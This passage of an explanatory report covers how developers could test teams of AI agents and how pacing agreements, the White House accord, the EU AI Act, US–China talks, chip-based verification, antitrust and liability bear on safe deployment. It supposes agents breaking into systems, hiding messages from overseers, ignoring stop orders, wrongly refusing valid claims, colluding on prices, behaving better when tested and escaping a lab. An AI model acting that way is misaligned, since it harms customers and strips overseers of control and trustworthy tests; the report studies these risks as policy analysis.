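- what happens when a person stops one agent, and when she stops all of them.

Shared mistakes matter because the buyer may count on agents to check each other. If two agents each miss 10% of errors independently, 1% of errors get past both. If they are copies that always fail together, 10% get past both, because the second agent catches nothing the first missed.

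The developer should decide what would block release before seeing any results. Reasonable conditions would be that

- an agent enters a system without permission, hides messages from its overseers or continues after an order to stop
- the team wrongly refuses more than, say, 3% of valid claims in any arrangement that a buyer could choose
- the team does clearly more harm than a single agent doing the same work.

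The limit has to apply to each arrangement, because an average can hide a bad one. If 35 arrangements wrongly refuse 2% of valid claims and one refuses 20%, the average is only 2.5%. But making many comparisons produces false alarms. If each of 36 independent comparisons has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is an 84% chance of at least one. The developer should repeat any test that gives an alarming result, using new claims, before deciding what the result means. If the result recurs, the developer could fix the arrangement or stop buyers from choosing it, and then test again.

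Rare failures are much harder to rule out. If 300 runs of an arrangement contain no break-in, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. At an insurer that handles 10,000 claims a day, that could still mean about 100 break-ins a day. Even 10,800 runs, 300 for each of the 36 arrangements, would have about a one-in-three chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, and the incidents at Irregular were rarer than that.

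A small test may also fail to predict what a large group will do. Suppose each agent has a one-in-1,000 chance per day of starting a harmful practice that the others then copy. This happens on about 0.5% of days among five agents and about 70% of days among 1,200. The developer could test groups of several sizes to see how quickly the danger grows with group size, then release the product to only a few buyers at first. Agents may also behave better in a test than in use. Critch and Krueger warn that a system able to distinguish testing from use could invalidate the test.

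A team can pass all of this and still do harm in combination with other companies' teams. A second test should therefore put several insurers' teams in one market, with customers who can switch company and a regulator who can change the rules. If the teams secretly agree on prices, the developer should withhold them. But if they faithfully advise every insurer to drop human review because that is the profitable choice, the result is more useful to the regulator than to the developer, since blocking one product won't help much when a rival's product would give the same advice.

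Research like this might also speed up deployment and leave society less time to agree on treaties, as Critch fears alignment research does. A good test for teams shows developers what to fix and gives buyers confidence. It could slow a release only if somebody could enforce the conditions for blocking one. If the developer alone runs the test and sets the limits, competition from a close rival gives the developer a reason to raise those limits.

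## What rules and agreements could make safe deployment general?

A developer can keep strict safety limits more easily if its rivals have to keep them too. Agreements and laws could help with four problems: careful developers bear costs that careless ones avoid, rivals don't trust each other to slow down, companies can use dangerous models in-house where outsiders can't see them, and third parties suffer harm without compensation. No single measure deals with all four, and in December 2026 most American measures were voluntary or still proposals.

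| Measure | Failure it mainly addresses | Who has to comply | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint pacing | Mistrust between developers | Every developer near the front | Outside evaluators inside each company |
| White House accord | Hidden use of dangerous models | The companies that signed | Internal teams and hired auditors |
| Mandatory audits | Unequal safety costs | Every developer the law covers | Auditors, with the law behind them |
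| EU AI Act | Unequal costs and harm to outsiders | Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU | The European Commission |
| US–China dialogue | Mistrust between states | The two governments | No agreed inspectors |
| Liability | Harm to outsiders | Anyone legally responsible for the damage | Courts, after the event |

### Slowing down together

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Simon Willison quotes their main request, that Washington back international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the employees wanted these tools to exist in case a slowdown became necessary, but did not ask for a pause. They argued that no company or country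 can slow AI down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Under his plan, companies would first let in embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would try to extend the limits worldwide.

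An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but has roughly the access of an employee. The evaluator can check whether a company follows the practices it describes, report incidents, and examine how it trains a model as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to having embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk replied "Dario is right" but outlined no policy.

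Evaluators could reduce mistrust by confirming that a company had slowed down, without its rivals needing access to the model. But evaluators have to be free to report their findings outside the company, and a company that let them in voluntarily can also end their access, perhaps when they have found a problem that would cost it money. They also can't vouch for a company that never let them in.

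By 30 November, Amodei was asking for legislation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for it. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprinted Axios article, lists his main suggestions, including mandatory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and government authority to block training or releases. He also suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

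This waiting period addresses hidden deployment, since a company can use a model to speed up its own research long before any customer sees it. Even 60 days is longer than the roughly seven weeks that a leading model has typically stayed ahead since 2023, so a company that waited alone could lose its lead. The rule would have to apply to everyone, and inspectors would need to know which models a company's researchers were using.

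On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. They warned that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". OpenAI's leaders therefore now accept a version of the claim that alignment is not enough. These limits would need an agreed way to compare machines with people, which is hard to devise when a model can beat every expert at one task and make a beginner's mistakes at another.

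thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts that careful operation can make the risks very small but doesn't argue for it. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a law that held every company to those standards would make competition fairer and still leave AI unsafe.

### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its text. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also promises to work with an independent outside auditor and to put an independent committee of its board in charge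 of oversight. Because the promises cover training, they should apply even to models a company never sells.

On 3 December the companies met government officials and agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

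Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce the accord in court. Its four clauses commit companies to fixing any problems, but not to pausing training or use of the model in the meantime. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

The accord also establishes no single testing method or common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If a thorough audit costs $5 million, a superficial one costs $500,000, and the public can't tell them apart, a company that only wants to say it passed will buy the cheaper one. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by someone in the audit business, argues that good auditors need protection from competitors who undercut them. Undercutting is a real problem, though auditors would profit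 from such protection.

### Laws that bind everyone

Laws are better than voluntary agreements at making safety costs equal because companies can't opt out of them. SB 315, an Illinois measure, makes audits mandatory. An audit law is most useful if a regulator approves the auditors, reads their full reports and can punish a company that hides a model from them. Otherwise companies can still shop for a lenient auditor.

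Federal law can also override state laws, which is called pre-emption. According to thezvi, Amodei opposes broad pre-emption and wants his federal principles to be a minimum. The federal government has mostly relied on requests. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order, signed in June, asks for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. At the end of November, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the calls for pacing had produced no new laws.

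The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and require developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

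The Act applies to American and Chinese developers that want European customers, but it is much weaker on models that stay in-house. According to its preamble, the rules for general-purpose models should not cover a model that its developer uses purely for internal processes, if those processes don't affect people's rights and aren't essential to a product or service for others. A company could argue that a model used only for research fits this description. The Act also excludes military uses. A developer that finds the rules too expensive can stay out of Europe.

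### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither American nor European law can make a Chinese developer slow down at home. In September the American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence". Both sides planned the next exchange for November.

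If AI agents escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked an American power company, a quick warning through the incident channel could stop Washington from treating the attack as deliberate. The channel would not prevent the escape, and it would work only if each government were willing to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival.

Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would include ways to test advanced models (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Afterwards he said the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US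 relations*, 2026). But at the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The summit produced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

A government can easily keep the military promise in form only. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's plan still counts as "involved", and a foreign government can't see how long he took. Each side also has reasons from the wider relationship to suspect the other. Three days before the summit, the United States further restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. Amodei supports such restrictions, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Global Times describing Amodei's pacing plan as an attempt to curb China's AI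 through "regulatory monopolies".

### Checking without exposing secrets

A treaty that limited training would need inspectors, but an inspector with full access could steal the model, so researchers have looked for ways to check a rival's training runs without seeing the parameters or the training methods.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) describes a scheme that uses the chips that train a model to help inspectors check whether a developer described its training truthfully. During training, each chip occasionally records a "hash" of the model's parameters, a short code that changes if any parameter changes but doesn't reveal the parameters. The developer also keeps a full record of the training run. Later, inspectors take a sample of chips, read the hashes, and ask the developer to show which run produced them. Computers that both sides trust then repeat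 small parts of that run and check whether the hashes match. The parameters never have to leave these computers.

Random sampling makes large violations easy to catch. If a secret run uses 5% of a developer's declared chips, checking 60 randomly chosen chips gives a 95% chance of including at least one used in the run (1 − 0.95^60). If the run uses only 0.5%, the chance falls to 26%. If the chips are in an undeclared building, the chance is zero, so Shavit's scheme also needs a way to track advanced chips from the factory onwards. Tracking is easier while few companies can make these chips. China is trying to build its own supply, and if it succeeds, tracking would depend on Chinese cooperation.

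Deployment is harder to verify than training. A model needs far fewer chips to run than to train, so a small hidden site might be enough to run one. Even at a declared site, the hardware does much the same work whether a model is answering customers or designing its successor. To enforce Amodei's waiting period, inspectors would probably have to see what researchers asked the model to do, which is what a company most wants to keep secret. American companies might let embedded evaluators see this under a confidentiality agreement, but the Chinese and American armed forces seem very unlikely to do the same.

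Inspectors and the party they inspect could instead agree on a program that searches the records on a sealed computer and reports only whether it found a violation. Both sides would have to trust the computer, the program and the completeness of the records.

### Could a safety agreement be illegal?

Competition law forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, because customers usually pay more for less as a result. An agreement to delay AI models can look like the same thing. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that a plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow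 development six days after Amodei's first essay appeared. By November, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) were advising companies on the legal risks in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

The risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Customers lose nothing if two developers tell each other about a flaw that lets agents escape from test machines. But if the developers agree that neither will release a model for six months, customers lose the benefit of competition during that time, however sincere the companies' reasons. Common testing standards fall in between, because they can improve safety but can also exclude a rival who tests differently.

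Lawmakers could protect harmless kinds of cooperation and leave the rest to the courts. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a bill by Senators Banks and Schiff that would create a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), in *AI & Antitrust*, asks whether even a coordinated slowdown needs special protection, since existing law may already be able to recognise genuine safety cooperation. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a "ruse" and propose ways to structure safety talks without one.

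If the government imposed a waiting period on all the companies, they wouldn't need an exemption, because none would have to make an agreement with a rival. They might still lobby for a period that suited the leading companies, but they would have to do so in front of people whose job is to object. This is a good reason to prefer public rules to private pacts when the aim is to delay products.

### When prevention fails

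If an AI system harms somebody despite these measures, liability can make the responsible company pay. The White House accord may help even though nobody can enforce it directly. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, including for companies that didn't sign. A victim might then argue that a developer without an outside auditor had been careless.

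Ordinary liability gives companies too little reason to prevent disasters whose damages they could never pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company risked a much larger one. Suppose an AI agent does $20 million of damage to a hospital's computers, and the court finds that releasing it carried a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, the larger disaster would have cost $10 trillion. One ten-thousandth of that is $1 billion, which a large company can pay, so the court adds it to the $20 million. The threat of such damages would give companies a reason to reduce the larger risk in advance. But the court has to estimate a tiny probability from very little evidence, and the method fails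 if the first accident is the catastrophe.

Society can also become more resilient to harmful uses of AI. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that restricting a capability becomes less practical as it gets cheaper and more people can develop it. They recommend measures that avoid harmful uses, defend against those that still happen, and remedy the damage. To counter AI-assisted hacking of a water company, for example, police could pursue people who sell hacking agents, the company could patch its software faster, and staff could keep practising running the pumps by hand.

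Adaptation protects people even from developers who ignore every agreement, but it takes time. In early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about four months on average, so defenders may have only a few months between a capability's first appearance and its spread. A pause on release could give them longer. Adaptation can't remedy extinction, though it might keep a smaller disaster from leading to it.

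### The case against

Delaying AI could also lead to deaths. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of these deaths, about six million more people would die because of a one-year delay. That is 0.075% of the eight billion people alive today, so the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, only if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. People who fear extinction will think the delay is clearly worthwhile. Others doubt that a year's delay would reduce the risk at all, and nobody knows how many deaths AI will prevent.

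Rules may also protect the companies that ask for them from smaller competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. If the required audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. Lawmakers could exempt small companies or pay for their audits. But a small company can modify a powerful open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so exempting all of them would leave some dangerous models unchecked.

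A government that can block training can also decide who gets powerful AI. It might stop a critic's company on safety grounds and let an ally's continue. In October, Trump chose his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead the task force on AI, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump said the task force would consult consumers and public interest groups, but it answers to the president, who is one of the people best placed to misuse obedient AI. A regulator that courts can overrule and several parties help appoint would be safer but slower, and a few months can matter in this field.

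The most common objection to an agreement is that those who don't sign it will win. According to Alberto, Trump's answer to the September proposal was that "whoever wins AI wins". ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes that Chinese developers would keep up their speed if American ones slowed down. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each new model for an extra six months before release, Chinese companies would get it six months later too, and the gap might hardly change. The delay would give testers more time without slowing progress inside the American companies.

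Limiting computing power would slow that progress, and it would give up more of the lead. If a developer's computing power doubles every six months and its progress depends on the number of doublings, giving up half its computing power sets it back six months once, after which it advances as fast as before. That would erase nearly the whole American lead if Chinese developers didn't slow down, but they would also have less to copy. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose part of its lead but probably stay ahead, which would let it regulate its own companies without waiting for a treaty. That conclusion is much less secure if Chinese companies need American models less than ChinaTalk estimates, or if they obtain enough chips to make the same advances themselves.
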